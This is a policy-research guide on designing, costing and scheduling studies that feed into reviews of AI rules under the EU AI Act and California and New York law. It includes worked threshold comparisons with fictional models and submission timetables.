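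Part of this disagreement is about the legal test. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety", so the agency may set a limit below the level at which harm is certain. The test for adding a use to Annex III allows less uncertainty, because the risk must be demonstrable. The same uncertain study could justify action under the American wording but not the European, however promptly the review took place.

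## Choosing a question and designing the study

An authority deciding whether to change a rule has to answer a legal question, such as whether a compute threshold still reflects the state of the art. Few studies answer such a question directly. Researchers can bring a study closer to the legal question by writing down, before they collect any data, which choices the authority has and what result would favour each one. If they cannot think of a result that would support leaving the rule alone, they need a different research question.

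### From legal test to research question

The table does this for four legal tests from the EU and California.

| Legal test | Measurable question | Result that supports a change | Result that supports leaving the rule alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The EU's compute threshold must "reflect the state of the art" | How many models are on the wrong side of the threshold, judged by whether they match the current leaders? | Many are, and another threshold would reduce the number | Few are, or no other threshold does better |
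| A use added to Annex III must pose a risk "equivalent to or greater than" that of listed uses | How often and how badly does the use harm people, compared with a similar listed use? | The harm is at least as great, within a margin set in advance | The harm is clearly smaller |
| A new EU prohibition must fill a gap that other EU law leaves | In what share of documented cases could an authority have stopped the practice under existing law? | No law covers a substantial, clearly defined group of cases | Existing law covers nearly all cases, even if authorities have not used it |
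| Outsiders should be able to verify whom California's definitions cover | How often do outsiders correctly work out whether a definition covers a model or developer? | A different definition leads to clearly fewer mistakes | The alternatives lead to as many mistakes or more |

The test about the state of the art requires two measurements for each recent model: its training compute, and how its capabilities compare with those of the leading models. Hobbhahn and colleagues published capability scores for 33 models from early 2025, using GPT-4o, which had a combined score of 0.99, as an illustrative reference. Llama 3.1 405B scored only 0.52, although Erben and colleagues put its training compute at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the EU threshold of 10^25. Qwen-2.5 72B scored 1.11, higher than GPT-4o, but its training compute was below the threshold.

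The same scores show how easily a measurement error can look like a finding. DeepSeek's R1, one of the strongest open models of the time, came third from last because it kept running out of tokens before answering. Hobbhahn and colleagues point this out, but anyone who reused the scores without reading the notes would count R1 as a weak model.

For the Annex III test, researchers can compare the new use with a listed one and set an equivalence margin beforehand. Suppose they want to know whether tenant-screening software wrongly refuses people about as often as credit-scoring software does. They decide that a rate up to one percentage point lower would still count as equivalent. They check 1,200 decisions of each kind and find wrongful refusal rates of 4% for tenant screening and 3% for credit scoring. The 95% confidence interval for the difference (tenant screening minus credit scoring)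 runs from about −0.5 to +2.5 points. The whole interval is above the margin of −1, so the result supports equivalence.

With only 100 decisions of each kind, the same rates would give an interval from about −4 to +6 points. Neither study finds a statistically significant difference, but only the larger one rules out tenant screening being much safer. A result of "no significant difference" from a small sample does not show that two risks are equivalent.

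When the European Commission compares risks, it weighs the severity of the harm as well as error rates. In its first yearly review, it decided that AI cameras for detecting traffic offences posed less risk than the law-enforcement uses already in Annex III, mainly because administrative offences have less intrusive consequences than criminal ones. A study of how often the cameras misread number plates would not have addressed this point, but a study of what happened to people after a wrongful fine might have. For tenant screening, researchers could interview refused applicants six months later to find out where they were living.

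The choice of listed use also matters because the uses in Annex III differ greatly in severity. Credit scoring is a sensible comparison for tenant screening, since both control access to something people need, but software that assesses asylum applications would be a poor one.

To test for a gap in the law, researchers need to combine legal analysis with real cases. For each documented case, two lawyers could independently record whether an existing prohibition covers it, which other EU laws apply, whether anyone tried to use them and what happened. The Commission plans to examine how the AI Act works alongside the Digital Services Act, the Data Governance Act, the rules on political advertising and consumer law, so the lawyers should consider at least those. If they often disagree about whether a law applies, clearer guidelines may be enough. If a law plainly applies but no authority has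 used it, the problem is enforcement, and a new prohibition could go unused too.

The Council and Parliament, not the Commission, added the ban on sexual deepfakes to the omnibus, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas. A study is easier for negotiators to turn into an amendment if it identifies the exact provision that falls short.

California's test of verifiability is best studied with an experiment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that existing compute rules rely on developers' self-reported figures. Researchers could recruit developers who agree to reveal their true figures at the end. Several outside teams would first estimate each model's training compute from public information, and the researchers would count how often each team put a model on the correct side of 10^26 operations. They would then repeat the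 exercise with other definitions, such as one based on research spending.

The outside teams could use some of the checks that Erben and colleagues list, such as finding out which companies own large computing clusters or looking for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. Most models in the sample should be close to the threshold. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of two would not put a model at 10^25 or 10^27 operations on the wrong side of the threshold, so a sample full of such models would make any method look reliable.

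### Making findings easy to use

Officials can use a collection of incidents much faster if it follows the law's categories. Researchers who collect incidents should record the facts that determine the category: what the system was for, who used it and where, what harm followed, and how the system contributed to that harm. The summaries in the Commission's first review sometimes lacked these facts. An official cannot tell from an entry such as "deepfake video, severe harm" whether Article 5 applies.

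Where a harm occurred also matters, since many incidents in the Commission's analysis happened outside Europe. Researchers can make a harm documented in Brazil relevant to the Commission by showing that the same product is sold in the EU, estimating how many people use it there and repeating the main test in some European languages. Evidence of local harm matters much less for California's review of definitions.

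A study that tests only one threshold cannot show whether another would work better. In *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, another study for the Joint Research Centre, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) scored 15 models on several cognitive abilities and tried a range of cut-offs for calling a model general-purpose. On their published averages, eight models qualify at a cut-off of 3.0 or 3.5, four at 4.0 and only OpenAI's o1 at 4.5. These counts are the same under each of three averaging methods, so officials can concentrate on the cut-off.

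Burden and colleagues think models that people intuitively regard as general-purpose, such as GPT-4o, qualify at about 4.0. But GPT-4o's average is 3.9, so with a threshold of 4.0, a small change in scoring would determine whether it qualifies. The researchers suggest publishing the reasons for a threshold as well as the number, and recalibrating the threshold periodically.

Because reviews recur, the data should be easy to update. Epoch AI projects that the number of models above 10^26 FLOP will grow from a few in 2025 to over 200 by 2030, so a threshold's error rate in one year may not predict its error rate in the next. Anyone can reuse the figures in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* if they credit the source, so studies based on them are easy to repeat. But the dataset's coverage depends on what companies publish, so a jump in the number of large models may only mean that companies have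 disclosed more.

Hobbhahn and colleagues would drop a capability test once the three best models are within one percentage point of the maximum score. They also suggest limits on money and time, such as $1,000 to run a test on one model or three days for one person to set it up and run it. When researchers replace a test, they should run the old and new versions on the same models at least once. Otherwise they cannot tell whether a change in scores comes from the models or from the test.

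### A worked comparison of thresholds

The following example uses ten fictional models to compare three rules: the EU's current threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and a cut-off of 80 points on a set of standard tests.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Test score (out of 100) | Matches the leading models in a full evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 × 10^26 | 94 | Yes |
| B | 2 × 10^26 | 90 | Yes |
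| C | 1.5 × 10^26 | 83 | No |
| D | 7 × 10^25 | 86 | Yes |
| E | 4 × 10^25 | 71 | No |
| F | 3 × 10^25 | 77 | Yes |
| G | 2 × 10^25 | 81 | No |
| H | 1.5 × 10^25 | 62 | No |
| I | 7 × 10^24 | 79 | Yes |
| J | 3 × 10^24 | 55 | No |

The last column comes from a long expert evaluation, which would be too expensive to run on every model. The researchers need it as an independent standard, because a test cut-off judged against the same test scores would make no errors by definition.

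A threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers models A to H. It wrongly includes C, E, G and H, which do not match the leaders, and wrongly excludes I, a small model distilled from a larger one. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP covers only A, B and C, so it wrongly includes C and wrongly excludes D, F and I. The test cut-off covers A, B, C, D and G. It wrongly includes C and G, whose developers trained them heavily on questions like those in the test, and wrongly excludes F and I.

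To choose between the rules, someone has to decide how bad each kind of error is. If wrongly including a model costs 1 unit, then:

total cost = models wrongly included + (models wrongly excluded × cost of excluding one)

The last three columns of the next table show the total if wrongly excluding a model costs 0.5, 1.5 or 3 units.

| Rule | Wrongly included | Wrongly excluded | Total at 0.5 | Total at 1.5 | Total at 3 |
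|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 4 | 1 | 4.5 | 5.5 | **7** |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1 | 3 | **2.5** | 5.5 | 10 |
| 80 points on the tests | 2 | 2 | 3 | **5** | 8 |

The 10^26 threshold is best if missing a capable model is less bad than covering a weaker one. The test cut-off is best if missing a capable model is between one and two times as bad, and the 10^25 threshold is best if it is more than twice as bad. Two people could therefore agree on every measurement and still recommend different rules. Researchers can report the points at which the recommendation changes, so that officials can apply their own judgment of how bad each error is.

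They can also supply some evidence on the effects of these errors. A wrongly included model takes up its provider's time and the AI Office's. If a full review took one person a year, the four models wrongly included at 10^25 FLOP would use a ninth of the yearly capacity of the Office's 36-person evaluation unit. The effect of wrongly excluding a model is harder to estimate, because it depends on how likely the model is to cause harm that supervision would have prevented, and on whether the Commission would notice the model and designate it individually.

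The legal test in Article 51 of the EU AI Act doesn't cover these costs, so a submission to the Commission should address the test with the error counts and present the costs separately.

In this example, a threshold of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP would cover A to F, wrongly including C and E and wrongly excluding only I. That is better than 10^25 or the test cut-off however serious each kind of error is, and better than 10^26 unless missing a capable model is less than half as bad as covering a weaker one. With so few models, this could easily be luck, so researchers should choose the threshold using one group of models and check it on another, such as models released later.

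Epoch AI's method for estimating compute is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If the compute figures came from outside estimates, an error of that size could put G, H or I on the other side of 10^25 FLOP. The researchers could repeat the calculation many times, varying compute at random within a realistic range, and report how often each rule performs best.

### Estimating a study's value for a decision

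Researchers with several possible studies can make a rough estimate of how much each would contribute to a decision:

decision value = chance of finishing before intake closes × chance the authority acts × chance the result changes its choice × size of the effect

Here an authority "acts" if it decides the question, even if it keeps the rule. The result "changes its choice" if the authority would have decided differently without the study.

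This example uses two studies for the Commission, and all its figures are invented. One study compares compute thresholds, to inform a delegated act. The other measures how much synthetic training data contributes to a model's capabilities, to inform the guidelines on counting compute. The size of each study's effect is the number of additional models classified correctly each year.

| | Threshold study | Counting study |
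|---|---|---|
| Chance of finishing before intake closes | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Chance the Commission acts | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Chance the result changes its choice | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Size of the effect (models a year) | 20 | 5 |
| Decision value | 0.96 | 0.72 |

The threshold study has the higher value, but reducing any one of its four figures by a quarter would make the two studies equal. The chance that the Commission acts is the figure most likely to be that far off. Past reviews are only a rough guide to it, and reasonable estimates could range from 5% to 40%. Across that range, the threshold study's value rises from 0.24, a third of the counting study's, to 1.92, more than two and a half times the counting study's.

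The ranking also depends on how much work each study takes. If the threshold study took twelve months of one person's time and the counting study took six, their values per month would be 0.08 and 0.12, so the counting study would rank higher.

The most useful part of the exercise is probably estimating how likely the result is to change the authority's decision. If the Commission would raise the threshold whether 40% or 60% of the covered models were behind the frontier, measuring that share more precisely would not affect its decision. Researchers can often find this out by asking an official what they would do with each possible result.

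The estimate has several weaknesses. Its factors affect one another, because a striking result can itself prompt an authority to act. It leaves out the value of a study that misses one review but informs the next, or that a different authority uses. It also counts every correct classification equally, although one model might be far more dangerous than the rest. For rare catastrophes, multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous effect can justify almost any study.

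Studies can also be wrong. If the threshold study had a one-in-five chance of pointing in the wrong direction, and a mistaken change did as much damage as a correct one did good, the expected effect would fall from 20 models to 12:

20 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 12

Its decision value would then be about 0.58, so a reliable counting study would be the better choice.

### Bias and null results

Researchers who choose a study because it could change a rule have a reason to want the result that changes it. They can also get that result in many ways, such as by choosing an unusually mild listed use for comparison or dropping an inconvenient test. In the example with ten models, someone who favoured capability tests could lower the cut-off from 80 to 76 points after seeing the data. The cut-off would then miss no capable models and still wrongly include only C and G, so it would look much better than it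 did at 80.

Researchers can guard against this by publishing their plan before they collect the data, including the margin, the comparison and the result that would count against a change. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), a preregistered study of correcting unwanted behaviour in language models of different sizes, is a useful example. The researchers chose their design using one part of the data and confirmed it on another. They also tested how sensitive the results were to their choices and labelled departures from the plan. When a rule is contested, it helps to show the plan to someone who would prefer the opposite result, because that person is most likely to notice a biased choice.

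A null result, one that doesn't support a change, can be as valuable to an authority as a positive one. If the Commission were about to raise the compute threshold, a study showing that 10^25 FLOP sorted models as well as any alternative could prevent an unnecessary change.

But a null result is useful only if the study was large enough to detect the problem. Take the software for deciding on firearms and driving licences, for which the Commission found little evidence of high risk. Nobody could tell from its report whether the software was safe or whether too few people had studied it. If researchers check a random sample of *n* decisions and find no serious errors, the true error rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as about:

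3 ÷ *n*

The upper limit is 3% with 100 decisions and 0.1% with 3,000. If a comparable listed use had a serious error rate of 1%, only the larger sample would show that the licensing software made fewer serious errors. An incident database cannot provide this evidence, because it does not record the decisions that went well.

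## Scheduling the study backwards from the decision

Authorities stop accepting evidence months before they report, so researchers should plan a study around the evidence cut-off. The report's due date is easier to find because it is usually in the law, but a study finished on that date will be too late for the review.

### The gap between the cut-off and the report

For its first yearly review of the AI Act, the European Commission analysed incidents reported up to 31 May 2025. It published the report on 20 May 2026, 354 days after that cutoff and 306 days after the public consultation closed on 18 July 2025. The California Department of Technology stopped taking input on 1 June 2026, 214 days before its report is due.

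Most of the EU's gap came from the Commission publishing late, whereas California chose its gap. If the Commission had published in early August 2025, as the Act required, the incident data would have been about nine weeks old and the consultation would have closed two weeks earlier. A researcher planning for the next EU review should therefore count back from the legal due date. If the Commission works to an August deadline again, it will probably stop collecting incidents around the end of May, even if it publishes the report late.

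Different kinds of evidence had different cut-offs. The AI Office put its questions to member states at meetings between 13 May and 5 June 2025, and the consultation opened on 6 June, after the incident data had ended. Someone could have described a late-June incident in a consultation response, but the Commission would not have counted it in its incident analysis. The database behind that analysis draws mostly on news coverage, so researchers who document an incident should publish it before the end of May, preferably where journalists will notice it.

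### Dates to 2031

In the table, "law" marks a date that a statute states or that follows from a period the statute sets. The intake periods are inferred from the first cycles or the authority's usual procedure, except for those of the two consultations with known closing dates.

| Date | Basis | Who decides | Likely intake period | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 or 2027 | Inferred | European Commission | None announced | Second yearly report on prohibited practices and Annex III |
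| 1 January 2027 | Law | California Department of Technology, then the legislature | Closed on 1 June 2026 | First recommendations on three definitions |
| 8 January 2027 | Set by the Commission (closing date for comments) | European Commission | Open now | Guidelines on the ban on sexual deepfakes |
| 1 May 2027 | Executive order | California Government Operations Agency | Early 2027 | Criteria for organisations that independently verify AI models |
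| 2 August 2027 | Law | European Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | First half of 2027 | Delegated acts limiting high-risk requirements that overlap with product law |
| August 2027, then yearly | Interval: law; month: inferred | European Commission | About May to July | Yearly report on prohibited practices and Annex III |
| 2 September 2027 | Law | European Commission | First half of 2027 | Guidance on how companies monitor high-risk systems after sale |
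| 1 January 2028, then yearly | Law | California Department of Technology, then the legislature | Spring of the year before, to about 1 June | Recommendations on three definitions |
| From 1 January 2028, then yearly | Law | New York Department of Financial Services, then the legislature | The year before, by direct contact | Recommendations on any part of the RAISE Act |
| 2 August 2028 | Law | European Commission | Mid-2027 to early 2028 | Reports on new areas for Annex III and on the AI Office's powers |
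| About 1 November 2028 | Law | European Commission | Until about April 2028 | Report on its use of delegated powers |
| About 1 May 2029 | Law | Parliament and Council | November 2028 to April 2029 | Renewal or loss of those powers |
| 2 August 2029 | Law | European Commission | Mid-2028 to early 2029 | Evaluation of the whole Act, perhaps with a proposal |
| About 27 October 2030 | Law | European Commission | Until about March 2030 | Report on the two delegated powers added in 2026 |
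| 2 August 2031 | Law | European Commission | Mid-2030 to early 2031 | Assessment of enforcement, perhaps with a proposal |

The May 2027 date comes from the Governor of California's executive order of September 2026, which a new governor could change. The guidance due in September 2027 will include a template for companies' monitoring plans, so evidence about which failures companies usually miss could affect what they record for years.

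The EU's compute threshold is not in the table because the Commission can propose a new figure at any time, or not at all. Researchers who study it have no deadline to work towards, so they need a result they can update within a few weeks.

Four EU dates fall between August 2028 and August 2029, and their intake periods overlap. A research group that ran a separate project for each date would probably run out of time, but the same dataset could serve several of them.

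### A timetable for California's second report

The department's second report is due on 1 January 2028. If the department closes intake at the same point in the year, researchers have until about 1 June 2027. A timetable starting on Monday 7 December 2026 gives them roughly 25 weeks.

| Weeks | Dates | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 7 December to 3 January | Choose the definition to study, write the plan and find outside reviewers |
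| 5–12 | 4 January to 28 February | Collect the data |
| 13–17 | 1 March to 4 April | Analyse the data |
| 18–21 | 5 April to 2 May | Get outside reviews and correct the study |
| 22–23 | 3 to 16 May | Write the short submission and send it |
| 24–25 | 17 to 30 May | Reserve |

Last time the department accepted only input that arrived before 1 June. If it uses the same wording in 2027, the last day to submit would be Monday 31 May, a public holiday, when nobody is likely to answer questions if the submission form doesn't work.

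Of the studies described earlier, the one in which engineers and lawyers apply the definitions to the same ten model descriptions should fit easily into 25 weeks. The experiment on how well outsiders can estimate training compute probably wouldn't, because developers first have to agree to reveal their true figures, and a company's lawyers can take months over such an agreement. A group that wants to run this experiment should start recruiting now and treat the 2028 intake as its deadline.

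If data collection runs late, reducing the sample is usually better than skipping the outside review. A smaller sample widens the margin of error, which researchers can report, but skipping the review may leave an error in the analysis that goes unnoticed until an opponent finds it.

The department's first report should appear during the scoping weeks. Researchers should read it before they fix their plan, because it may recommend a definition that will be considered in the second cycle. They should also follow the bills in the new legislature, which takes office on the day this timetable starts. Wolffe (2026) reported in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations from the governor's review.

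If one of those bills changes a definition during 2027, the change will ordinarily take effect on 1 January 2028, the day the second report is due. A study that tests only the current definition could then describe a rule that is no longer in force. Also testing the main proposed definition, such as one based on research spending, would protect against this but add some work.

### From recommendation to law in California

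Suppose the department adopts a study's conclusion and recommends a new threshold on 1 January 2028. A legislator then has to put the threshold in a bill, normally by the deadline for new bills in the second half of February. Legislators can introduce an outline and fill in the details later, so a researcher can still help with the text after the deadline.

Both houses must pass the bill by 31 August. The governor then has until 30 September to sign or veto it, if the calendar matches the one for 2026 described in WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Most new California laws take effect on the following 1 January, so this one would ordinarily take effect on 1 January 2029 at the earliest. In this timetable, that is 580 days after intake closes and 22 months after data collection ends.

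The 2028 session is also the last of a two-year legislature. If a bill has not passed by the end of August, its sponsor has to reintroduce it in the next legislature, which pushes the earliest ordinary effective date to 1 January 2030.

A bill can take effect as soon as the governor signs it if two thirds of each house pass it as an urgency measure. Newsom has also said he would like the current AI bills to go through a special session so that they take effect immediately, but Wolffe thinks Governor-elect Becerra is more likely to call it. Researchers can't count on either, but both are reasons to have a short version of the results ready early.

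A study's recommendation should account for this delay. If the number of models above 10^26 operations is growing quickly, a threshold that sorted models well in February 2027 may sort them badly by 2029. The submission should therefore forecast how well the threshold will sort models when the new rule could start to apply, and give a margin of error.

### A yearly measurement for the EU

A study that repeats its measurement every year can inform every yearly review of Annex III and the 2028 report on delegated powers, rather than just one of them.

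Researchers could, for example, repeat the earlier comparison of tenant screening with credit scoring every year, using the same method to check 1,200 new decisions of each kind.

| Round | Fieldwork | Results ready | What the results can inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | February to April | Mid-May 2027 | The 2027 yearly review and the preparation of the 2028 evaluation |
| 2028 | January and February | End of March 2028 | The 2028 yearly review and the report on delegated powers |
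| 2029 | January and February | End of March 2029 | The vote on renewing the powers and the 2029 yearly review |

The first round has a later deadline only because it starts from scratch. From 2028, the results should be ready by the end of March, because nobody knows when the Commission will stop taking evidence for the report on its delegated powers. If the Commission leaves itself as much time as California's department did, the cut-off will be 1 April 2028. If it repeats the 306-day gap from the first EU consultation, the cut-off will be 31 December 2027, and only the first round will be in time. Researchers should write up the 2027 results as a complete study, in case the later rounds arrive too late or never happen.

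Repeating the study also makes the estimate more precise. In the earlier example, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in wrongful refusals ran from about −0.5 to +2.5 percentage points. If the rates stay the same, combining two rounds narrows the interval to between just below zero and about +2 points, and combining three narrows it to between about +0.2 and +1.8. The first round can show that tenant screening is not much safer than credit scoring, but all three are needed to show that tenant screening is worse.

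Year-to-year changes are much less certain. With 1,200 decisions a year, a fall from 4% to 3% could easily be due to chance, so nobody should present it as a trend.

The gap between credit scoring and tenant screening might widen during the study because credit scoring improves. High-risk requirements apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027, but not to tenant screening unless the Commission adds it. Even within credit scoring, the amended Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, generally covers a system that was already on the market only if its design changes significantly after that date. From the first round, researchers should record when each product went on sale and when its developer last changed it. Without those dates, they could not tell later whether a product improved because of the law.

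A group that studies prohibited practices could use the same calendar. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that the AI Office, national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor would begin enforcing the prohibitions in August 2026. By the end of May 2027, these bodies will have had ten months to open cases. The 2027 review is the first in which researchers can compare the harms they find with how the prohibitions were enforced over a substantial period.

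The yearly measurement for the compute threshold would be the number of models it misclassifies. The yearly reviews do not cover the threshold, but the results could inform the report on delegated powers and any delegated act on the threshold adopted before that report.

### Submitting the results

Officials reading hundreds of responses will look first for an answer to their question. On California's form, the first sentence could be: "Keep the threshold at 10^26 operations, because outsiders identified covered models as accurately with it as with any alternative we tested." The study's main numbers and its largest weakness can follow in about a page. A researcher with nothing to add on the other two definitions should leave those sections empty.

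The full study should be online, with a version number, a permanent link, the data and the code, before the short answer is submitted, so that officials can cite the study and sceptics can check it.

Contact with officials is most useful before intake opens. Researchers can ask when it will open, how long it will last and whether the authority will accept an update afterwards. They can start with California's mailing list and information sessions. New York's office has less information to work with because its first report is a year away, but it is already operating. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the office, known as DIGIT, had opened registration for large frontier developers, which must register by 1 January 2027.

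The European Commission must take account of findings from the AI Board, Parliament, the Council and other relevant bodies, so it helps if one of them has already discussed a study. The Advisory Forum is a good body to approach. According to Uuk, in November 2026 it elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe and Catarina Santos Nunes of the analytics company Starkdata as co-chairs. Their two-year terms will cover most of the period when evidence is gathered for the 2028 reports. At the same meeting, the AI Office presented a survey of recent developments in capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, so it is collecting evidence on these subjects without a public consultation.

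### Updating the results

New models will appear between the submission and the decision. Researchers can decide in advance what will trigger an update, such as the release of a model that beats every model in the study, and rerun the same analysis when that happens.

A single model release can reverse the recommendation. In the earlier example with ten models, suppose that missing a capable model is 1.5 times as bad as covering a weaker one. The weighted errors then add up to 5 for the test cut-off and 5.5 for the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the test cut-off is slightly better. If a company then releases a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP that matches the leaders but scores only 78 on the tests, the test cut-off misses it and its total rises to 6.5. The compute threshold covers the model, so its total stays at 5.5 and it becomes the better choice.

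Anyone submitting such a narrow result should state how little it would take to change it. The update can be a page long and should begin with whether the conclusion still holds. California's department may not read an update sent after the cut-off, but legislators and their staff can use new evidence until the vote.

### When the plan goes wrong

An authority may stop accepting evidence early or never announce that it is accepting any. The warning sign is the lack of an announcement by the time of year when the last round opened, as with the EU assessment due in 2026. Researchers who wait for an EU consultation could miss the review, so they should send their results to a national authority or a member of the AI Board instead. In California, if no new form has appeared by mid-April, they should ask the department in writing and prepare a version of their results for the legislative committees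 that will receive its report.

Reviews often run late, and researchers can easily mistake the delay for extra time. A consultation that never opens, or a due date that passes without a draft, suggests the review is behind schedule. It is safest to submit by the original date and then ask whether officials will accept an update. Officials sometimes cite newer material anyway, as they did in the first EU report, but they choose it themselves, and they did not reopen the incident analysis there.

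Sometimes politicians settle the question before the review is finished. The early signs are a bill, an executive order or a negotiating text on the same subject, as happened with sexual deepfakes in the EU. California's governor gave his advisers 59 days in the autumn of 2026, a third of the 25-week timetable. Nobody could have designed and finished a careful study in that time, but a group that already had data could have sent the advisers a provisional result.

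For this reason, it helps to write a two-page summary as soon as data collection ends, label it clearly as preliminary, and update it as the analysis proceeds. If negotiations begin, the group can add the exact provision it thinks should change and send the summary within days. Negotiations could open again in the EU before the evaluations due in 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the omnibus's changes are more cosmetic than real and mostly gave Brussels more time.

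A study can also go to an authority with no power to act on it. This problem is the easiest to detect early, because whoever scopes the study should be able to name the provision the authority would use. A group that wants New York's office to raise the compute threshold, for example, will find no such provision and could send the same data to the legislature instead.

Repeal or federal preemption would be harder to recover from. A bill in Congress to override state AI laws would give months of warning, and a lawsuit usually would too, but an executive order can be revoked in a day, as President Biden's was. Researchers can limit the loss by collecting data that would be useful under more than one law. A study that classified every model against thresholds of both 10^25 and 10^26 operations would still be relevant in the EU if California's law were repealed or preempted, and would help Congress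 if it wanted to set its own threshold.

The last danger is that newer models make the results outdated. Singer and colleagues write that risks which were hypothetical when SB 53 passed had become documented concerns within about a year. The warning signs are that new models score near the maximum on the study's tests, or that most of the models it covers are no longer on sale. If the method still works, updating the study may be enough. If it doesn't, researchers can still publish how quickly the old result went out of date, which would help an authority decide how often to revise a threshold.
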